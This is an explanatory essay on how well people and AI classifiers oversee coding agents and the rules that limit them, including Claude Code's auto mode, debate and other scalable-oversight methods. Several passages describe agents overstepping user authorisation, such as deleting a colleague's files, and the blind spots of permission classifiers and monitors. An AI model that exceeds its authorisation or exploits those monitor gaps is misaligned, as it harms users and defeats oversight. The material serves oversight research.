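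Doctors are sometimes right to ignore an alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) examined 382 medication alerts and found that only 28 were clinically relevant. The study deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the share of relevant alerts may be higher overall. A doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right about 354 but would have missed all 28 relevant ones.

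Experts can also measure a reviewer by re-examining past decisions, as these studies did. This finds real faults instead of invented ones, but it takes a lot of expert time, and the experts may miss the same things the reviewer missed.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a planted-fault test of people who supervise an AI agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

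Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse about 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, then after 50 prompts they were hardly distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones.

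This decline fits research on fading attention, but it may partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them may well reach the fiftieth sooner, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the timing of the swap.

The overall figure also has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had much less reason to stop and read a destructive command than a developer whose home directory it would delete. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the results measure the group's reliability but can't be used to identify which individuals were reliable.

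Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making its automatic alternative the default. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026), disputes a different result from the same announcement. It reports attacks that succeeded up to 80% of the time in a small sample, whereas a test commissioned by Anthropic recorded no successes. It would be good for someone else to repeat the approval experiment with developers working on their own code. But even if the true catch rate were three times Anthropic's figure, people would still be approving most of the dangerous commands.

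The 97% approval rate is much weaker evidence. Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users click by reflex, and they may, but most prompts are for safe, routine commands. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a rate of 93%. The two percentages don't show whether users have since become less careful, Claude has become less likely to propose anything objectionable, or more of the prompts now concern trivial commands.

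### The rules people write for themselves

Claude Code's settings files are better evidence of how people treat rules, because users can write "allow" rules there that stop the prompts from appearing. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for Bash, the program the agent uses to run typed commands.

Many of these rules permit almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5% of them allow every command outright, and another 43% are rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command that starts the programming language Python. A Python program can delete folders, upload files and run other commands, so this rule blocks very little, even though it may look narrow for a developer who works in Python.

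It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote an extremely broad one. Otherwise, about half did. The broad rules matter less now because auto mode ignores them and sends the commands to its classifier.

A broad rule can be a considered choice. Someone who runs an agent on a disposable machine with no valuable data may reasonably decide that permission prompts are a waste of time. That could also explain some of the 25% of interactive sessions that start with permission checks switched off. But `Bash(python:*)` is a strange choice for someone who has thought it through and wants no limits, because a rule that allows everything is just as easy to write. Many of these rules more likely exist because Python prompts kept appearing and the user wanted them to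 stop.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that they pay limited attention to what agents do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. People probably describe their own habits as more careful than they are.

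Careful code reviewers were not much better. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often waved through at least one type of action, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to wave actions through than those who did not (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. A company would therefore have to test its reviewers on rules, and not assume that its best or most worried code reviewers will be good at approving them.

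### How long did the reviewer look?

The time a reviewer spends on an item is a second signal, and software can record it without planting anything. It is mainly useful for catching approvals that were too fast. A reviewer who approves ten pages in five seconds has not read them, but one who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else.

The best records of approvals come from judges. Police in the United States generally need a judge's approval to search a home, and they apply with an affidavit, a sworn statement of the evidence. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) studied 33,465 reviews from Utah's electronic system, which logs when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. Excluding applications that the police withdrew, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually.

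| Decision | Number | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2 min 50 s |
| Denied | 2,195 | 6 min 54 s |
| All, including withdrawn | 33,465 | 3 min 3 s |

More than one review in ten took a minute or less. In one case, a judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search without knocking, based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Reading all of them in that time would require a speed of about 3,500 words a minute, over five times the fastest the researchers considered. Longer affidavits got hardly any more time. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After adjusting for other factors, however, the researchers found that every 600 extra words went with about one extra minute of review.

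Judges took more than twice as long to deny an application as to approve one. In theory a denial could be quicker, because a judge can refuse after finding one missing element but must confirm every element to approve. The researchers think judges open an application expecting to approve it and slow down only if something looks wrong. Paperwork may explain part of the gap, because the recorded time includes entering the reason for a denial.

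Utah's courts reject these conclusions. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) quotes a statement that the data contained inaccuracies and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. The two sides may disagree more about what the numbers mean than about the numbers. A few very long reviews can raise an average without affecting the median. The researchers' average was about 9 minutes without the 17 longest reviews and almost 23 minutes with them. So the average could be 12 minutes even if half of all reviews took three minutes or less.

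Short reviews could still be good if nearly all the applications deserved approval, and de Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many did. They also found that some judges approved almost everything while others in the same district approved less than 80%. Judges take turns on duty, so they should see similar applications, although some police officers admitted to waiting for a judge they preferred. The spread means judges apply different standards, but it doesn't show whose standard is right. A company could make the same comparison more reliably by assigning rule changes to its reviewers at random.

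Second, the researchers read some of the approved warrants. Most of a random sample of 231 seemed justified, but several relied on very thin evidence or covered too much. They also read 40 that judges had approved within a minute. One, approved in 39 seconds, authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" and did not identify the owner. The officer had apparently filled in the form wrongly, and the judge's warrant reused the same text. The error probably did no harm because the officer knew whose phone it was. A software agent with a permission that broad might not know what its limits were meant to be.

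### When the rubber stamp says no

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that reviewers read what they refuse, either. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described a system called PXDX at the American health insurer Cigna. An algorithm flagged tests and procedures that didn't match the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who estimated that 50 claims took 10 seconds.

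Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. The timing makes that hard to accept, since nobody can open and assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The former executive who developed the system also said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

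Some of the refusals were wrong. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed over a $350 vitamin D test and lost, then won when an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial, so a low number of appeals would have been poor evidence that its doctors were deciding well. ProPublica later reported that patients on Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which go through a different process, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance and won about 80% of those appeals. That success rate may overstate how many refusals were wrong, because the people who appealed may have had the strongest cases.

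Complaints are even less useful for judging rules that allow too much, because nobody has reason to complain until an agent has done damage. A reviewer who learns only from complaints will hear mostly about rules that block too much, and will gradually learn to approve looser ones.

Speed alone is weaker evidence of a rubber stamp when the same item keeps coming back. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (2022) studied hospital doctors in Singapore, who dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts. About 80% of these dismissals took under three seconds, and about 15% took under one second. Some of this was surely habit, but a doctor saw an average of about eight alerts during a single patient's stay, and may have dismissed the later ones quickly after considering the first. For a safety rule, a fair time limit would depend on whether the reviewer had seen something similar before.

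### Is a rule change more like a plan or a prompt?

Claude Code can write a plan and ask the user to approve it before starting work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Both come from the same product, so the difference may mean that people read plans and click through prompts, but it doesn't prove this.

The higher refusal rate for plans doesn't show that plans make users review more carefully, for the same reason that a 97% approval rate doesn't show carelessness. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands. A user who rejects a plan may only want to add a detail, and people who ask for a plan may be more careful than average. Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in plans, so it is unknown how often users would catch them.

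There are good reasons to expect users to pay more attention to plans than to prompts, though this is inference. Plans arrive less often, and because each one covers more work, approving a bad one wastes more time. Most importantly, users can compare a plan with what they wanted. A developer who may not remember what every option of a deletion command does still knows whether they asked for a new database.

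The survey by Wu and colleagues fits this explanation. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. These figures partly depend on how often each problem arises, and agents probably misunderstand tasks far more often than they issue risky or destructive commands. Even so, people seem most at ease judging an agent's work against their own intentions.

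A rule change affects many later actions, as a plan does, but it often looks like a prompt. The temporary-file exception is one short line of code, and a reviewer with 200 changes a week would see it in a long queue of similar lines. Reviewers probably respond more to how a change looks than to its consequences. The popularity of `Bash(python:*)` suggests this, since the people who wrote that rule were making a lasting decision, and many seem to have treated it as a way to get rid of an interruption.

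If so, a company might get better reviews by presenting rule changes as plans. An odd example comes from Cigna, whose officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list in 2014. A presentation seen by ProPublica estimated that the change would cause more than 17,800 extra refusals a year, save about $2.4 million and create "a negative customer experience". Cigna made the change. The decision is open to objection, but the officials could see the rule's likely effects in terms they understood, while the doctors who later signed the refusals could not see as much about any patient.

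For the temporary-file exception, the equivalent sentence might be "The agent will be able to delete any folder whose name contains `tmp`, including customers' folders." Someone has to check that the sentence is true, because a model that was wrong about what its rule does would write a misleading one. Grouping related changes into fewer, larger proposals would also make them more like plans, but a bad change is easier to hide in a large group, and Cigna's doctors approved refusals 50 at a time. A company could test whether the new format helps by planting the same fault in the old and new formats and counting how many reviewers stop it in each.

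## Can a second AI system do the review?

Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers did, and its catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer. A model can also read 200 rule changes in a few minutes. A second model is therefore an obvious candidate for reviewer, but it may also miss problems, including the same ones missed by the model whose work it checks.

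### How auto mode replaces the approver

When an agent in auto mode wants to do something, Claude Code decides in up to three steps:

1. Software allows some actions without consulting a model. These include reading and searching files, commands covered by a user's narrow allow rules, and edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later.
2. Most other actions, including typed commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. This is a model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
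3. If the answer is to block, the model examines the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person makes the decisions again.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic hides the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved the action. It hides the outputs because a file or web page may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse at catching dangerous actions. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

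In March 2026 Anthropic published results for the filter alone and for the full process. An action is "overeager" when an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Test | Fast filter alone | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real overeager ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 invented ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

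The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. The 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

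The August figure, 89% of planted commands blocked, comes from an easier test. Those commands were clearly dangerous, while an overeager action can look like sensible problem-solving. Between the two tests, Anthropic also strengthened the classifier against invented attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company, and the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

### When nobody has stated the limit

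Outside researchers found much higher miss rates when they gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately vague limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report that auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because more than a third of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. The classifier also missed 70% of the bad actions it did check. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload.

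In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on three products and found why the checkers missed so much. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves because the request didn't specify whose files could be deleted. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke limits that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool results.

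The researchers then added the missing limits to each request and submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Bad actions missed, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing limits. It didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second look, which the product treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

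Yang and colleagues also found that checkers miss more bad cancellations when tool outputs are hidden. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, which doesn't show a checker whose job it is. In a common test procedure with the limits stated, checkers missed 60% of the bad cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. Hiding the outputs may still be right for an agent that reads untrusted web pages.

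The researchers took the added limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. The researchers did not test partial or mistaken ones. The checker would presumably follow a bad rule as faithfully as it followed these limits, so the results are no evidence that it could spot one.

### What does a person add?

The August study makes it possible to work out how much the testers would have added to the classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow from the totals:

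| | People blocked | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, people and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. People caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those. The commands that got past the classifier were perhaps less obviously dangerous, which would have made them harder for people to catch too.

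This is a very small gain for answering every prompt, but it comes from people who were mostly clicking through. Someone who caught half of the classifier's misses would raise the total to 94.5%. However, the testers were not acting as a backup to the classifier, and people who know it has already passed a command may look even less closely, as Skitka's students did when they had an aid. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which seems right because the study provides little evidence about careful reviewers.

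### Shared blind spots

A company could add a second AI reviewer instead of a person. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same things. Suppose each misses a share p of bad items, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical:

share missed by both = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same flaw 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. The second reviewer then catches 45% of the flaws the first one missed, instead of 90%.

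Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a version of this formula that allows for unequal error rates. They tested 15 models on true and false statements, and measured errors both in the models' answers and with probes that read their internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two reviewers each miss 10% of problems, that difference would lower the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%, which is still more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were unrelated.

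Even this gain depended on the kind of probe. Pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of the false statements, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family, but the different-family pairs did slightly worse with another kind of probe. Accuracy may matter more than variety, since by the same formula two reviewers from one family that each miss only 5% would jointly miss about 2%.

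More reviewers don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the panel worth about as much as two independent judges:

effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel did no better than its best member (72.0% against 71.8%). Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences. The models are also fairly old, but newer ones may not be more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors.

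### Models that judge their own work

The most closely related reviewer is the model that did the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge the same actions both in a fresh conversation and as a follow-up to one where the models appeared to have taken those actions. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it looked like their own. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure code change. The effect was strongest when the model had actually taken the action.

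Telling a model that it had written something did not by itself cause this bias. Reviewing in a fresh conversation is therefore an easy precaution, and auto mode should avoid the worst of the problem because its classifier judges actions separately from the agent's conversation. Guillemot's model, which reviewed its own cleanup design, may not have had this protection.

A fresh conversation doesn't remove every kind of favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and each model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

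Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 has drawn criticism on these grounds. The previous model, Opus 4.7, summarised Opus 4.8's training records for review and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles. A variant of Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview also helped run the automated audits. These models all come from one company and probably share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

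Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit the judge's biases, but cited a test of whether the judge favoured work labelled as Claude's and concluded that this was not a large influence. The test detects only favouritism that depends on the label, and the medical results suggest that most favouritism doesn't. A label test also can't reveal a mistake that both models make. The outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs is a better answer to the concern about bias, although it covered fewer scenarios.

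### Do developers act on what AI reviewers write?

AI code reviewers are already common. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the agent-written pull requests that Duma and colleagues studied. It is less clear whether developers find such comments useful, because the results of two large studies differ widely.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 AI comments and found that developers had marked 72.9% of Copilot's as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

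The studies counted different things. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the merged code had moved closer to it. Their figure is better evidence that a suggestion changed something, but it understates how often the AI reviewer found a real problem. In a sample of 383 suggestions that developers answered but did not adopt, 24% led to a different fix and another 29% were wrong.

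Developers also reject comments because the reviewer doesn't know enough about the project. Among 470 discussions of unresolved comments, Cynthia and colleagues found 112 in which the developer explained that the code was intentional and 67 in which the suggestion was incorrect. An AI reviewer of safety rules would probably make similar mistakes, such as objecting to an exception that the company has good reason to allow.

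*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, by Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), covers 1.02 million pull requests and reports that reviews involving AI agents were often faster but not better, judged by the number of warning signs in the process. One sign is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's requests. This is always true at a company that has an AI system review everything, so the result is little evidence of how many faults get through. The adoption figures don't measure that either, because they leave out comments the AI reviewer failed to make, which may be the most important ones for a safety rule.

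### From judging actions to judging rules

Testing whether a reviewer can judge an action is easier than testing whether it can judge a rule. A researcher can plant a command that deletes the home directory, and everyone will agree on the right verdict. The right verdict on a rule depends on every action the rule will be applied to, including actions by tools the agent doesn't have yet. Auto mode's error rates therefore don't carry over to rules. The findings on shared errors and favouritism probably do, at least roughly, because they appear in several quite different kinds of judgement.

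The closest direct evidence comes from *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), which tests a check on access rules that a model has extracted from written policies. The researchers inserted 650 errors, such as a rule that covered a whole patient record when the policy sentence mentioned only one part. A checking model found 94.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct rules.

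They also ran the whole check, which combines the model with fixed software tests, on the system's real output for 714 sentences. It flagged 75 of them, including 26 of the 31 with real errors. A person who read only the flagged sentences would read about a tenth of the output and miss five errors. If a similar share were flagged for the two reviewers who receive 200 rule changes a week, they would have 21 changes to review, which would take just over five hours.

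The model and the software tests caught different errors. In the most common kind of error, the system failed to turn a permission or duty into a rule, so the model had nothing to judge. One of the software tests checked for exactly this, and 10 of the 11 sentences it flagged were errors. Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another model.

This method can show whether a rule matches its sentence, but not whether the sentence is good enough. If a refund policy never mentions store credit, a rule that also leaves it out will pass.

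Reading a model's summary of a rule is not a safe substitute for checking the rule either. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that models were excellent at summarising access policies but struggled with the complicated rules inside them. Its example is a policy that should give developers access to `project-data/*` but gives them access to everything that begins with `project-`. "Developers can read project files" would be a fair summary of both the intended policy and the actual one, so it would not reveal the error.

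### Who reviews the reviewer's criteria?

An AI reviewer needs criteria, and somebody has to check those too. In auto mode, Anthropic supplies a fixed template that tells the classifier how to interpret actions and the user's wishes. Customers can edit three other parts, which list what the classifier should trust, what it should block and which exceptions it should allow. A badly chosen exception could do the same damage as a bad allow rule such as `Bash(python:*)`, and the people who wrote that rule can also write exceptions.

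A company could ask another model to review the criteria, but that model would need criteria of its own, which would also need review. Replacing the model with fixed software doesn't solve this problem. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which compares the two, points out that software can apply a wrong or incomplete rule with perfect consistency. It concludes that models can be useful evaluators inside a structured process but are less convincing as the sole authority.

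In practice, the chain can stop at a document short enough for people to read properly. Auto mode's default criteria contain just over twenty block rules. At 15 minutes per rule, a person could review them all in a little over five hours, and wouldn't have to do it every week.

Even an improvement to the reviewer can create new misses that reading its criteria won't reveal. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier with Apollo Research's help, it caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic learned this from attacks with known answers, which Apollo had withheld from Anthropic.

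People also have to supply some criteria because no model has the information. In the file-deletion task of Yang and colleagues, the checker could not identify a colleague's files as off limits until someone wrote that down.

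## Can scalable oversight let people judge rules they could not check alone?

A person who writes an AI reviewer's criteria has to know what could go wrong with a rule, and often they don't. Researchers have proposed several methods, together called scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people make judgements they could not make alone. A model might point out faults, argue a case or answer small questions. These methods rely on the assumption that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it.

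### Is checking easier than making?

A claim that a safety rule is faulty is often easy to check. Suppose someone says the temporary-file exception is unsafe because it allows `rm -rf /tmp/scratch ~/`, which would also delete the home directory. A reviewer can test whether the rule allows that command without running it. This takes a minute, even if finding the command took a day.

A claim that the exception is safe is much harder to check, because it covers every command an agent could issue:

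the exception is safe if, for every possible command, the rule blocks it OR it does no harm

One bad command disproves this, but a thousand harmless ones don't prove it.

The premise that checking an answer is easier than finding one is appealing partly because of a result people expect in computer science. Problems in the class NP have solutions that are easy to check once found, and most computer scientists believe that some of these solutions are far harder to find. Critics object that NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easier in general. Checking can be harder for other problems. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

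Supporters reply that a reviewer can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. Likewise, a reviewer could refuse the temporary-file exception until it covers only one folder that the agent's software creates for each session. This is a good answer when a simple version of the rule exists. It is weaker if the model has learned what looks obviously safe to the reviewer, because then a rule can look simple and still be wrong.

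Supporters also point out that even if nobody can easily tell whether software is secure, people can usually confirm a correct report of a particular weakness. AI systems could therefore search for weaknesses and leave people to confirm them. Critics answer that fixing one reported weakness after another never establishes that none is left. How reassuring it is when a search finds nothing depends on how good the search was. Suppose 10% of proposed exceptions contain a dangerous hole, and a model finds 80% of those holes and raises no false alarms. Among the exceptions it passes:

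share that still contain a hole = (0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%

With 200 such changes a week, the model would find 16 holes and miss four. That is a large improvement, but it does not prove that any particular exception is safe.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that research on making AI systems safe is easiest to evaluate when the goal is to improve a number, and somewhat harder when it calls for experiments or mathematics. It is hardest when people can only think about it, as in philosophy, where they have a weaker record of reaching agreement. Reviewing a safety rule can involve all of these, since a reviewer can look at the rule's F1 score, try it on new commands, and consider whether a half-finished download in `/tmp` should count as temporary. AI help seems most promising for trying new commands, because the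 reviewer can see the result.

Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A manager's code review may catch an employee's innocent mistakes but not bugs the employee has deliberately hidden. The review can still be good enough if the manager has other reasons to trust the employee. People who review AI-written rules often have fewer such reasons to trust the AI, so they need a better check of the rule itself.

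He doubts that AI help can always provide one. He suggests that a large team of ordinary online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if the task were split into small pieces and AI systems debated the details. A deletion rule is far simpler than string theory, so this should be less of a concern for a security engineer than for a non-technical customer approving a policy in Cedar.

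### What would the reviewer see and decide?

The simplest method is a critique. One model writes the exception, another lists its faults, such as the command with two targets, and the reviewer tests whether each one is real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in model-written code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. A reviewer can quickly dismiss an invented fault in a deletion rule by testing it. A real fault that the critic doesn't mention is more dangerous, because the reviewer may overlook it too.

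Debate gives the rule's defender a chance to answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each gains by exposing the other's false statements. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

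Suppose one system, Alice, defends the temporary-file exception and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob argues that the check only tests whether a path begins with `/tmp/`, so it would allow `/tmp/../home/ana`, which leads to Ana's home directory because the two dots mean "go up one folder". Alice answers that the check converts every path to its full form first. Bob replies that the version on the company's servers skips that step. The reviewer now has to look up one line of code, and if Bob is right, the exception fails.

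If Alice is right, the exception passes, even though the reviewer has heard only one objection. That result is reasonable only if Bob chose his strongest objection. Irving and colleagues expect training to produce debaters that do this, since a debater that opens with a weak objection will tend to lose.

They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. They replace the person with a fast program as the judge:

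- Working alone, the judge can solve only problems in P, the class of problems that have a fast solution.
- If someone gives it an answer to check, it can handle problems in NP.
- If two perfect debaters argue in front of it, it can settle any problem in PSPACE. This covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

The shortest debate has one statement from each side. Alice wins if:

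there is a defence x such that, for every objection y, the judge still sides with Alice

The words "for every" are what a reviewer can't check alone, and the method hands that part to Bob.

Longer debates work by narrowing the disagreement. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, and the same approach works for a log of deletions. Suppose Alice says the new rule would have blocked 312 of 1,024 logged deletions, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Alice gives a count for each half of the log, and Bob picks the half he disputes. After ten rounds of halving, they disagree about a single deletion, which the judge checks.

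The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge answers the final question correctly. Irving and colleagues describe these arguments as "analogies only". The judge in their own experiment was an image classifier, not a human, and two AI debaters showed it pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

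Iterated amplification starts by splitting a question into smaller ones. A reviewer might ask one copy of a model which tools can delete files, another how the check handles a command with several targets, and a third which teams keep data in `/tmp`. The reviewer combines the answers into a verdict. Developers then train a model to imitate the reviewer working with these assistants, and use the new model to help with harder questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this method with debate because both are meant to automate and extend human judgement. The method's weak point is that it relies on the reviewer to ask the right questions, so if the reviewer never asks about store credit, no assistant will address it.

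In recursive reward modelling, people rate simple work, such as summaries of what a rule allows, and developers train a "reward model" to predict those ratings. The reward model helps train an assistant, which then helps people rate harder work, such as whole exceptions to a rule. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a chain in which increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly powerful systems. Rating is therefore closer to approving a process than approving a rule, because a reviewer's rating shapes rules that no person has seen yet.

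| Method | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | The exception and a list of alleged faults | Whether each fault is real |
| Debate | The argument that led to one disputed point | Who is right about that point |
| Iterated amplification | Answers to small questions about the exception | What the answers add up to |
| Recursive reward modelling | The exception and an assistant's report on it | What rating it deserves |

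### When neither side can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can sometimes win by making an argument too complicated to refute. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes work from 2020 in which debaters with the wrong answer built long chains of argument, and their honest opponents could not find a short rebuttal. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. For example, Alice could defend the temporary-file exception by claiming that each of 500 scripts that delete files is safe. Bob may be fairly sure that one of them isn't, but not know which.

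In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. A large code change would need documentation detailed enough to answer any plausible criticism.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, instead of having to find the false claim. Alice then has to pick an estimate and show that it is too high or too low. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins. An argument that nobody can assess therefore fails, which seems the right default for a rule that would let an agent delete more files. But Alice can also lose with a correct argument if small changes in Bob's estimates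 would overturn it. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the paper's main theorem, which came from how the original version defined this kind of fragility.

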